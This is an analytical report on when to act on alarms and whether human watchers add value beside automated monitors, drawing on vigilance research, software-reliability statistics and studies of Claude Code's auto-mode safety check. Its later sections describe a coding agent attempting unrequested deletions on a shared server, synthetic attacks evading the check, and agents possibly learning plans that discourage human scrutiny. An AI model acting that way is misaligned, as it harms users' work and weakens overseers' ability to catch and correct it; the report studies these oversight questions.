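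Evidence from emergency departments also suggests that people respond selectively to alarms. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals over two months. Staff acknowledged the most severe alarms in a median of 11 seconds and less severe ones in 132 seconds. When there were 100 more alarms an hour, staff took less than one second longer to acknowledge the severe alarms and about 21 seconds longer for the others. The researchers couldn't tell true alarms from false ones, and staff can press a button to acknowledge an alarm without treating the patient. Still, these figures don't support the idea that frequent alarms make staff slow to answer all of them.

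Unlike a nurse, the factory's technician gets too few false alarms to exhaust her, about 20 a year, but she also has less information. A nurse can tell a lethal-rhythm alarm from a loose sensor and knows which patients are fragile, while the technician may know only that her phone is ringing and that many earlier trips were wasted. The factory could send her the temperature trace and the estimated probability of a fault with each alarm. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game*, cite earlier research in which people decided better with numerical risks than with a single best guess, though still not as well as they could have. Explaining false alarms afterwards may also help. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note on public warnings, reports that people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond just as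 well to the next warning.

If people respond less as false alarms increase, the best threshold rises. Roulston and Smith show this with a model in which the share of warnings people obey equals t, the probability at which the forecaster issues them. If the forecaster warns at 10%, people obey one warning in ten. When acting costs almost nothing compared with the loss, the standard rule puts t near zero, where people would ignore almost every warning. If forecast probabilities are spread evenly between zero and one, the loss prevented is proportional to t(1 − t²), which is greatest when t is 1/√3, or about 58%. Britain's Met Office used a similar figure, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather.

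Raising the threshold helps much less when events are rare. When Roulston and Smith assumed that confident forecasts were uncommon and that people had very little tolerance for false alarms, raising the threshold reduced expected costs by less than 5%. People in that version of the model respond only to near-certain warnings, which can rarely be given. Roulston and Smith acknowledge that the real relationship between false alarms and response is poorly understood.

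A simple calculation for the factory counts lost attention as part of the cost of a false alarm. Suppose the monitor calls the technician instead of cutting the power. A false alarm still costs $300 directly, but each extra one per year also makes her ignore one more alarm in 1,000. The factory has a fault every two years on average, so the ignored alarms add 0.001 × 0.5 × $2 million, or $1,000 a year, in expected fire losses. Each false alarm therefore costs $1,300 in total, which raises the threshold from 0.015% to 0.065%, above the base rate. On the same bell-shaped curves, the cheapest setting now gives about 12 false alarms a year instead of 28, but misses 1.7% of faults instead of 0.7%.

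If she ignored the same share of alarms no matter how many were false, the best threshold would not change, because fires prevented and wasted trips would fall in the same proportion. So the factory needs to know how her response changes with the number of false alarms, and the hospital studies give no reliable figure for that. An automatic cut-off avoids the problem unless somebody disconnects it. Drew and colleagues note that clinicians sometimes permanently disable alarms that bother them.

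### Scoring monitors by the value of their alarms

Developers usually compare monitors without choosing a threshold or deciding how serious each kind of error is. A common measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it is worth acting on alarms from monitors that do well on such measures.

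The researchers studied simulated robot arms controlled by two AI models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They saved the state of the simulation at regular points in each attempt, then restarted it from those points to see what would have happened under different responses. They ran 1,562 original attempts, 262 of which failed, and 128,340 restarts.

Whether the robot could still succeed depended as much on the response as on the robot's state. In one main test, 66 attempts failed. Only 14 of them contained a point from which the robot still had a reasonable chance of success if it carried on. That number rose to 34 with the addition of a scripted recovery, in which the arm paused, sometimes lowered and released the object, and then drew back. In some other tests, the script made recovery less likely.

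The researchers also calculated the value of stopping the robot and starting again. They gave a reset a cost of 1 and a typical successful attempt a cost of 0.1. Stopping a doomed attempt early saves the time that the robot would have wasted, while stopping a good attempt costs a reset and another try. The highest false-alarm rate at which stopping still pays is

f* = p / (1 − p) × (share of failures caught × time saved per catch) / cost of a false alarm.

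One monitor alarmed when the arm had made no progress for a while. On the same main test it caught 88% of failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220, so each catch saved about 0.09 of a reset. Each false alarm wasted the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, and 13.7% of attempts failed. With these figures, the formula gives a break-even false-alarm rate of 1.01%, but the monitor's actual rate was 7.25%. Acting on its alarms therefore used about 28% more resources per completed task than ignoring them. Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would break even at a false-alarm rate of only about 3%.

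No monitor was demonstrably better than never intervening on either of the two main tests. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of the eight combinations of monitor and response never raised an alarm on the test data. Responding to alarms with the scripted recovery instead of a reset cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but didn't make any monitor clearly worthwhile. Monitors did better where failures were common. One monitor reduced the cost on some tests with deliberately weakened robots. Its largest saving, 0.04 of a reset per task, came where 34% of attempts failed.

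Five standard measures of detection and timing, applied to 15 combinations of monitor and test set, gave 61 favourable results out of 75. But comparing each monitor's costs with those of never intervening gave no favourable results. AUROC doesn't account for the base rate, the costs or the threshold, so it can't show whether a monitor's alarms are worth acting on.

The usual way of calculating AUROC also gave the monitors credit for a useless signal, the length of the attempt. Every failed attempt ran to the 220-step limit, while successful ones ended sooner, so a program that only counted steps scored a perfect 1.000. When the researchers used only the early part of each attempt, the AUROC of the no-progress monitor fell from 0.979 to 0.637. Thresholds were also unreliable, even for another monitor that ranked failures well. Its threshold was chosen to give a false-alarm rate of 5%, but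 the rate on new data was 26.5%.

*RESCUE* isn't evidence that the factory should ignore its monitor. The simulated failures wasted time but broke nothing, so the loss was small compared with the cost of a false alarm. With the costs in the main test, c / (c + L) is about 85% for a stop at the first step and rises as less time remains to be saved. For the factory it is 0.015%. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose their costs rather than measuring them, and they warn that real robots could suffer damage and delays that the simulation leaves out. It would make sense to accept far more false alarms for a robot that could crush someone's hand than for one that might fail to pick up a bowl.

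Developers can publish more useful information without knowing every user's costs. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.97 for its best monitor on two sets of robot tasks, along with false-alarm rates and how early or late the alarms came. A user who knew how often the robot failed, and what a stop and a failure cost, could combine that knowledge with the paper's figures to decide whether to act on the alarms.

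### When acting on a false alarm is the catastrophe

Acting on a false alarm from a nuclear early-warning system could be a greater disaster than missing a real attack, whereas the false alarms discussed so far have only been a nuisance. On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre outside Moscow when a satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. In later interviews he said that he had expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, that he didn't fully trust the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected from high clouds set off the satellites' detectors.

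The same formula applies, but c is now the harm from starting a nuclear war by mistake, and L is only the part of the loss from a real attack that an immediate launch would prevent. A launch would not stop the missiles already in flight, so L could be far smaller than c. If c were 100 times L, the probability of a real attack would have to be above about 99% to justify launching.

A single alarm about a very rare event can't justify that much confidence. If the chance of an attack on a given night is 1 in 100,000, and the system always detects an attack but gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000, then the probability of an attack after an alarm is about 1%. For that probability to reach 99%, the evidence would have to be nearly 10 million times as likely in an attack as on a peaceful night. If Petrov was right that a malfunction was more likely than a real attack to produce a report of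 only five missiles, the low number was evidence against an attack.

Each response needs its own alarm threshold. Warning a superior or checking the radar does little harm if the alarm is false, so a 1% chance of attack easily justifies both, though it comes nowhere near justifying a launch. Petrov's job was to assess and report the warning, and he had no authority to launch missiles. Historians disagree about what would have happened if he had reported the warning as a real attack. Whether his decision prevented a nuclear war, as is often said, depends on how his superiors would have weighed that report against everything else they knew.

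Nuclear strategy also differs from the factory case because an enemy can respond to the choice of threshold. A country known never to launch on warning might look easier to attack, which would raise the base rate. But a country known to launch readily gives its enemy a reason to strike first in a crisis. The formula takes the base rate as given, so we can't use it to decide which effect is stronger.

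Ordinary machinery can have a milder version of the same problem, because an emergency stop may itself be dangerous. If cutting the factory's power had a 1% chance of causing $2 million of damage, perhaps by stopping a cooling fan, a false alarm would cost $20,300 instead of $300. The threshold would rise from 0.015% to 1%, which is 20 times the base rate. The factory could keep the low threshold for a harmless response, such as calling the technician, and use the higher one for cutting the power.

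## What a watcher catches that the monitor misses

Whether to keep a watcher beside a monitor depends heavily on d, the share of the monitor's misses that the watcher would catch. A wrong estimate of d can distort the decision as much as a wrong miss rate, yet it is easy to test the monitor carefully and merely assume how much the watcher would catch.

### Attention, rarity and reliable machines

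Psychologists began to study watchkeeping because of failures in the Second World War. British airmen hunting German submarines over the Bay of Biscay looked for small blips on a radar screen during long flights. They missed more blips as the watch went on, despite extensive training and an obvious motive to do well. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his Clock Test, people watched a pointer move in regular steps and reported an occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session, according to the review *Vigilance and Target Detection*.

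Many later experiments found the same decline, which is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes. If the factory's watcher followed that pattern, she would spend more than seven hours of an eight-hour run performing at her lower level. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that Mackworth found a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to pay attention had no effect.

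The decline doesn't appear in every task. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments by Adams and his associates in which people watched between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours and got little or no worse, although they missed signals throughout. In another experiment, with three displays, performance declined from the first signal. So the half-hour figure is only a reason to test the factory's watcher late in her shift.

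Researchers also disagree about what declines. A person who reports fewer targets may have become worse at telling them from harmless events, or may want more evidence before speaking up. Many experiments point to the second explanation, because false alarms fall along with correct detections, but others have found a real loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate add that people may stop paying attention for a while, by looking away or daydreaming, which would also reduce both kinds of report. The remedy depends on the cause. A watcher who has become reluctant to raise the alarm might improve if her manager told her that an unnecessary stop costs only $300, but that wouldn't help someone who has stopped looking.

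People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment from the 1960s in which a row of six disks appeared every two seconds, and people had to report when one disk was slightly larger than the others. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%. As targets became rarer, people detected a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms, as if they needed more evidence before reporting one. That would be a bad adjustment at the factory, where a miss costs thousands of times more than a false alarm.

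Even when targets were rarest, that experiment presented about 36 an hour. The factory has one fault every two years, and its monitor misses one every 200 years. No laboratory can reproduce events that rare, and the effect of their rarity could well be larger than any effect measured in the experiments.

A reliable monitor gives the watcher another reason to stop checking, because checking almost never finds anything. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, distinguish this complacency from *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. They cite research in which experienced programmers supervising AI coding agents treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code which passed its automated tests was correct. These shortcuts save time and usually work, so a programmer has little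 chance to learn when they fail.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can leave an operator with a job that nobody could do well. She was writing mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. In her account, a designer who considers people unreliable automates as much as possible, and the operator gets whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate. The operator is usually left to check that the automatic system is working, and to take over or call someone more experienced when it isn't.

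Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years supervising a machine may have become inexperienced again. Their knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they acquire this knowledge mainly by running the process and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never have had that practice.

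An operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Operators of manually controlled plants would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who suddenly has to take over has no time for this and must act on very little information. She also takes over when something is already wrong and the process needs unusual handling.

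Bainbridge took Mackworth's work to show that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. So an automatic alarm has to watch for unlikely abnormalities. But the alarm can also fail, and somebody has to notice when it does, which is another long watch for an unlikely event. Some managers require a written log to make people pay attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

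In Bainbridge's last premise, a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, often faster and with more information. The operator then can't check those decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how the operator could know which ones to accept. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone, may need the greatest investment in training.

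The argument about skill is strong for an aircraft or a chemical plant, where someone must keep a complicated process stable, but it matters much less at the factory, where the watcher only has to cut the power. Bainbridge herself recommended automatic shutdown for processes that are simple and cheap to shut down. Her claim about attention goes further than the evidence, because a 10% fall in accuracy does not make the job impossible. The extreme rarity of the events is probably a better reason to doubt a watcher than the length of the shift.

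The "impossible task" depends on the person and the computer judging the same question from the same information. A watcher near the heater might smell burning after a temperature sensor had come loose, so d could be high for that kind of fault. If she is looking only at the monitor's display, she may see nothing wrong. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a failure by correcting for it until it can't any longer. For instance, if the heater's insulation were failing, a controller could keep adding power to hold the temperature steady, and the display would look normal. General findings about attention can't determine d for a particular process, because d also depends on what the watcher can perceive that the monitor can't.

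### People and a monitor on the same commands

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. Users originally had to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's post *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026) introduced an alternative in which an automated check reviews actions before they run and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. In this report's terms, the check is a monitor and the user who approves commands is a watcher.

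For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, the company hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but didn't know on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose. Anthropic also put the same commands to the automated check. Its published totals are enough to fill in a table of who caught what:

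| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | All commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| All commands | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the check blocked 89%. Whether to keep a person beside the check depends on how many of the check's misses people catch, which the second row shows. The check missed 116 dangerous commands and people stopped 6 of them, so d is about 5%. Requiring both to approve each command would have reduced the misses from 11.0% to 10.4%. In the factory calculation, the low value of d was about the same, and the watcher wasn't worth her wage even if a fire cost $200 million.

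People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%. They stopped 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked, and 13.6% of all the commands. At that overall rate, they would have caught about 16 of the check's misses. The commands that got past the check were apparently harder for people too, so their overall rate overstated how many of the check's misses they would catch.

The estimate of d is uncertain because it rests on only six catches. If the 116 commands were independent, the true d could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Even 11% would leave 9.8% of the dangerous commands undetected. If a few kinds of command account for most of the 116, the estimate is less certain than the 2% to 11% range implies.

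People also did worse as sessions got longer, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more approval requests. The check's performance stayed flat. If the share they caught of the commands the check missed fell in the same proportion, d would be only about 2% late in a session. This resembles Mackworth's decline, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who got through 50 requests may have been faster and less careful from the start.

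The study has important limits. Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the results while announcing that the product would become the default for most of its users. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose. That probably made them less careful than a programmer working on their own database, although knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful.

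The comparison also covers only dangerous commands. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% means little without a false-alarm rate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the best available figure: an earlier version blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions by the company's employees. There is no matching figure for the testers.

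Finally, the testers and the check judged the commands separately, so the calculated d assumes that a tester would have made the same choice with the check running beside her. If she knew that a command had already passed the check, she might look at it less carefully. But if the check dealt with the routine commands and sent her only a few doubtful ones, she might look more carefully. Finding out would require an experiment in which testers and the check work together.

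Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model rated how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those in which users approved actions by hand contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and those who approve commands by hand may do so because their work is riskier. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either arrangement led to harm overall.

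### When only the user knows what she wanted

Anthropic had reported a worse result for the check when it described the system's design. It collected 52 real cases in which Claude Code had tried to do something dangerous that the user had not authorised. In one incident of the kind that concerned the company, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of development in a software project), and it tried to delete copies on a shared server. The check missed nine of the 52 actions, or 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could easily be 10% or nearly 30%.

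The reason for the misses matters more for d than their exact rate. In most of the misses it examined, Anthropic found that the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The words "clean up" alone don't show whether a user wants the agent to delete shared work. The user knows what she meant, so she has information that the check lacks, just as the factory's watcher does if she can smell smoke.

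The August experiment gave people no such advantage. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and the planted commands were recognizably dangerous without any context. The 5% catch rate therefore may not apply to an attentive programmer supervising her own work. If she caught half of the monitor's nine misses, the combined miss rate on those 52 actions would fall from 17% to below 9%. If she caught only 5%, it would stay above 16%.

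Some of the 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused permission, so people do catch such actions. The others were discovered only afterwards. But we can't use the collection to estimate how often people catch such actions, because a refusal was one of the ways an action got into it. An action that a person approved and nobody later noticed would be missing from it.

Anthropic itself wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand. In August, after the experiment with the testers, it still advised people to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business depends on. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a far higher miss rate than Anthropic's on deliberately ambiguous tasks. The paper attributed the difference to the workload and did not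 consider it a contradiction. Personal review is therefore most useful where the user's intention is in doubt and the possible damage is large, provided the user actually does the reviewing.

### Can better working conditions raise d?

A supporter of human supervision could reply that the testers had a badly designed job. People are unlikely to read their fiftieth approval request of the day carefully, but they might do better with fewer and more interesting decisions. Anthropic's usage data give this reply some support, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval but only 3% of its requests to carry out individual actions.

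The difference shows that users engage with plans, but not that they catch more dangers. Someone may reject a plan because it is slow, ugly or not what she had in mind. Most individual commands are harmless, so approving 97% of them could be reasonable. The experiment is better evidence of inattention, because refusing was always the right answer. To test whether reviewing plans improves safety, somebody would have to plant dangerous steps in plans and count how many people noticed them.

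Many users have also chosen to see fewer approval requests. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips approval, and that 62% of users have used that mode or turned off approval requests for shell commands. A company that expects its programmers to review everything would therefore need to find out how many still do. If a programmer caught half of the check's misses among the commands she reviewed, but reviewed only one in ten, d would be 5%.

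Mitchell and colleagues blame the design of AI agents and of the workplaces that use them. They argue that supervising agents wears down the attention, judgement and expertise that supervision requires, and that developers should treat the supervisor's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. Their proposals include:

- Fewer and larger decisions. The agent works freely within set limits and then presents a complete piece of work for review, after software has checked whatever needs no human judgement.
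- Deliberate friction. The user writes down her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, or answers a question such as what assumption her approval rests on.
- Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks.
- Regular practice at doing the work without AI, to keep up the knowledge that a reviewer needs.
- Separate roles, so that the person who approves an action isn't the one who benefits from approving it, and no productivity targets that discourage careful review.
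- Measurement of the supervision itself, for example by checking whether people spend less and less time on each review while approving just as much.

This is a position paper, and it doesn't test these measures together. Older research supports some of them; breaks, for instance, restored performance in Mackworth's experiments. At the factory, two watchers who took turns every half-hour would cost $300 a run instead of $150. For a fire costing $200 million, the pair would be worth paying for only if together they caught more than 30% of the monitor's misses. Rest might achieve that if the watchers had been missing visible signs of trouble because they were tired, but it wouldn't help them catch faults they had no way of perceiving.

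Other measures have drawbacks that are harder to quantify. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike systems that make them think harder, and that recording how long someone spends on each decision is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for other purposes. A supervisor who knows her employer is timing her could also keep each request open longer without reading it.

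Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise during a complicated task. They also worry that agents could adapt to people in a harmful way. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, the agent may learn to produce plans that discourage scrutiny. The value of d would then fall even if the supervisor stayed as attentive as before. They present this as a possible failure, without evidence that it has already happened.

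Their most useful proposal for estimating d is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the supervisor notices. An employer could then order a break, a change of task or further training for a supervisor who kept missing them. Planting errors also means that watchers see faults more often. If the factory simulated one fault a week, its watchers would see about 100 simulated faults for every real one. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people trained with frequent signals did better in later tests, even when those tests had few signals.

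Bainbridge objected to the similar idea of making the computer fail more often to keep the operator alert, because she thought the operator would stop trusting it. She mentioned a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer. The objection is weaker if watchers know that their employer plants some faults and learn soon afterwards which ones were simulated. They then have no reason to blame the monitor for those faults, and they get the feedback that reduced the decline in Mackworth's experiments.

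The estimate of d also depends on which errors are planted. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only 5.2% of those that the check had missed, so a test with ordinary dangerous commands would have overstated d by a factor of about 2.6. The factory should simulate faults that its monitor is known to miss, such as a loose sensor or a slow failure that the controller masks, both at the start of the shift and late in it.

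Improving the monitor may still be the better use of money. In Anthropic's experiment, doubling d from 5% to 10% would have reduced the combined misses only from 10.4% to 9.9%. The safety firm Apollo Research tested auto mode with synthetic attacks and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then revised the check. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had used some of those attacks to revise the check, and because they were all synthetic, the miss rates don't show how often it fails in ordinary use. But on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the revised check still caught about half of those the original had missed, while missing about 2% of those the original had caught. To match the drop from 12% to 7%, a watcher would have had to catch about 40% of the original check's misses, eight times the 5% that testers caught in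 Anthropic's experiment.

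## How much evidence shows that misses are rare

A real factory would need evidence that its monitor misses only 1% of faults, but its own records would provide little because it has only one fault every two years. Anthropic, by contrast, could test its check on more than a thousand dangerous commands.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the monitor has faced N faults and caught them all in time. If its true miss rate is e and the faults are independent, the chance of N catches in a row is (1 − e)^N. Statisticians conventionally rule out any miss rate that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the solution of

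(1 − e)^N = 0.05.

If a monitor catches ten faults out of ten, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate, e, is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 25.9%. The monitor could therefore still be missing about one fault in four.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives a shortcut called the *rule of three*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small e the logarithm of 1 − e is about −e, so e is roughly 3/N. A hundred trials without a miss therefore can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 300 clean trials by the rule and 299 by the exact formula. The factory would need about 598,000 runs to meet 299 real faults, which would take about 600 years at 1,000 runs a year.

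The monitor would have to miss far fewer than 1% of faults to have a good chance of passing a test that requires it to catch 299 in a row. A monitor that misses exactly 1% would pass only about 5% of the time, and one that misses 0.1% would pass about 74% of the time. If the factory allowed one miss, it would need 473 faults to show with the same confidence that the monitor's miss rate is below 1%.

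The factory may not need to show a 1% miss rate, though. It only needs to know whether the miss rate is below the break-even rate for paying a watcher, which depends on the cost of a fire and on d, how much the watcher adds to detection.

| Cost of a fire | d | Break-even miss rate | Faults caught without a miss | Years at the factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.05 | 300% | None needed | 0 |
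| $2 million | 0.8 | 18.75% | 15 | 30 |
| $200 million | 0.05 | 3% | 99 | 198 |
| $200 million | 0.8 | 0.19% | 1,597 | 3,194 |

If a fire costs $2 million and the watcher would catch only 5% of the misses, the factory can replace her without knowing anything about the monitor's miss rate. The evidence is hardest to get when the loss is large and the watcher is good, which is also when replacing her wrongly would be most expensive.

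### Deaths per mile and failures per hour

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same formula to driverless cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car's rate was no higher, its developer would need about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's test fleet covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015, less than 0.5% of that distance.

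The figure of 275 million miles applies only if the cars cause no deaths over that distance. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. The developer would have to observe about 96 deaths to be that precise. Safer cars would have to drive even further, because deaths would be rarer.

Aviation has an even more demanding target. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the requirement that critical systems in airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, so the requirement isn't absurd. Littlewood and Strigini questioned whether anybody could show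 that a complex program had met it.

In one model, an observer starts with no opinion about how often a program fails and then watches it run for t hours without a failure. The chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is then t / (t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer can give only even odds that the next 1,000 will also be failure-free. The observer would have to watch a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds on another billion.

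Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In one command-and-control system, the testing time up to the 40th failure was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and by the 130th failure it was 70 times. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also add a new fault, and only another long run without failures would show that it hadn't.

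They found that other kinds of evidence help less than engineers might hope. If a company's design method has produced ten sufficiently reliable programs out of ten, and we start with no opinion about the method, the estimated chance that the eleventh won't be reliable enough is still one in twelve. Two programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, much as Anthropic's testers did worse on the commands that had got past its check. A mathematical proof applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Combining all this evidence supports a stronger claim, but not one several orders of magnitude stronger.

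Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody could yet validate such extreme reliability in complex software. One way they suggest to avoid the problem is to design the surrounding system so that no program has to be that reliable. They cite British nuclear guidance that barred assessors from ever assuming that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, showing even that failure rate by testing takes about 30,000 demands without a failure.

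Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the argument after about 20 years and still considered it valid. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but an assessor then had to ask whether the simulation was realistic and whether the software that judged the results was correct. Some readers had thought they were claiming that nobody could demonstrate a failure rate below a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They explained that the limit depends on the system and on what evidence can be collected about it.

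A 1% miss rate is far below ultra-high reliability. The factory needs only 299 faults to show a 1% miss rate, but collecting that many is difficult because faults occur so slowly.

### Planted faults and near misses

The factory could create faults on purpose, by loosening a sensor or feeding the monitor a false temperature trace while the heater is in a safe state. At one test a night, 299 tests would take about ten months.

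The result applies to real faults only if the planted ones are equally hard to catch. A monitor that catches every planted fault will still miss 5% of real faults if one real fault in ten is of a kind that nobody thought to plant and the monitor misses half of those. Planting more severe faults doesn't guarantee that the result will apply to real ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, so a program can pass a severe test and fail a mild one. Anthropic's check missed 11% of the commands in the experiment with paid testers and 17% of the 52 real actions, although the second figure is based on only nine misses.

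The tests also have to differ from one another. If the factory plants the same ten faults thirty times each, and the monitor responds the same way to every repeat of a fault, the factory has in effect run only ten trials and can't rule out a miss rate of 25.9%.

A tester can plant more of the difficult faults and correct for this afterwards, which statisticians call *importance sampling*. Say 90% of a factory's real faults develop quickly and 10% slowly, and the tester plants 150 of each. The monitor catches all the fast ones and misses 15 of the slow ones. It has missed 5% of the planted faults, but its estimated miss rate on real faults is 0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1%. If slow faults made up 30% of the real ones, the same results would give an estimate of 3%.

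DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes a more elaborate version in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* (2026). It uses a statistical model to find the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions and concentrates its tests there. It draws some tests from ordinary conditions in case the model is wrong, then weights every result by how common its conditions are in real use. In simulations of a car following another car and of a small drone, the method gave tighter limits on the failure rate than random testing. DNV acknowledges that the limits hold only if the simulator is realistic and the assumed mix of operating conditions is right. The weighting also can't correct for a kind of fault that never appears in the tests.

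Near misses, such as crashes that kill no one, are another substitute, with the advantage that they are real events. In Kalra and Paddock's figures, American drivers had 190 reported crashes and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, or about 174 crashes for every death. A few million miles without a crash are enough to show that a driverless car crashes no more often than that. Estimating its death rate from its crash rate, however, requires assuming the same ratio of crashes to deaths, and the ratio could easily be different for driverless cars. A car that never scrapes a bumper while parking but sometimes fails to detect a pedestrian at night would have few crashes, but a high proportion of them would be fatal.

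The number of *disengagements*, in which a human driver takes over from the car, is a worse proxy. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) consider the trend in disengagements useful for planning but argue against basing safety claims on it. Drivers might take over less often because the car has improved, or because they have come to trust it too much.

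At the factory, the near misses might be temperature surges that settle by themselves. If there were 30 a year, it would take about ten years to test the monitor on 299. Catching them all would be good evidence that it detects surges, but not that it can detect a failing cable that causes no surge until the last minute.

### Starting from earlier confidence

Unlike the zero-failure formula, Bayesian inference uses what the factory knew about the monitor before its first fault, including how the supplier built it and how similar monitors have performed. The assessor starts with a *prior*, which gives a probability to each possible miss rate, and multiplies each probability by the chance that a monitor with that miss rate would have produced the observed record. Rescaling the results to add up to one gives the *posterior*, the updated probability of each miss rate.

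If the factory starts by treating every miss rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the expected miss rate after the monitor catches N faults in a row is 1/(N + 2). After four faults it is 16.7%, which is below the 18.75% break-even rate for a $2 million fire. A manager who wants only the lowest expected cost could therefore send the watcher home after about eight years instead of 30. However, this result depends heavily on the prior, which is hard to defend because it implies that a new monitor is as likely to miss more than half of all faults as to miss fewer.

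Zhao and colleagues warn that people who have to specify a complete prior usually add assumptions they can't justify. These assumptions matter little when there is plenty of data, but a few trials without a failure can't correct a bad prior. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only a limited belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this target." Many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the claim the least support after the observations, and reports that level of support.

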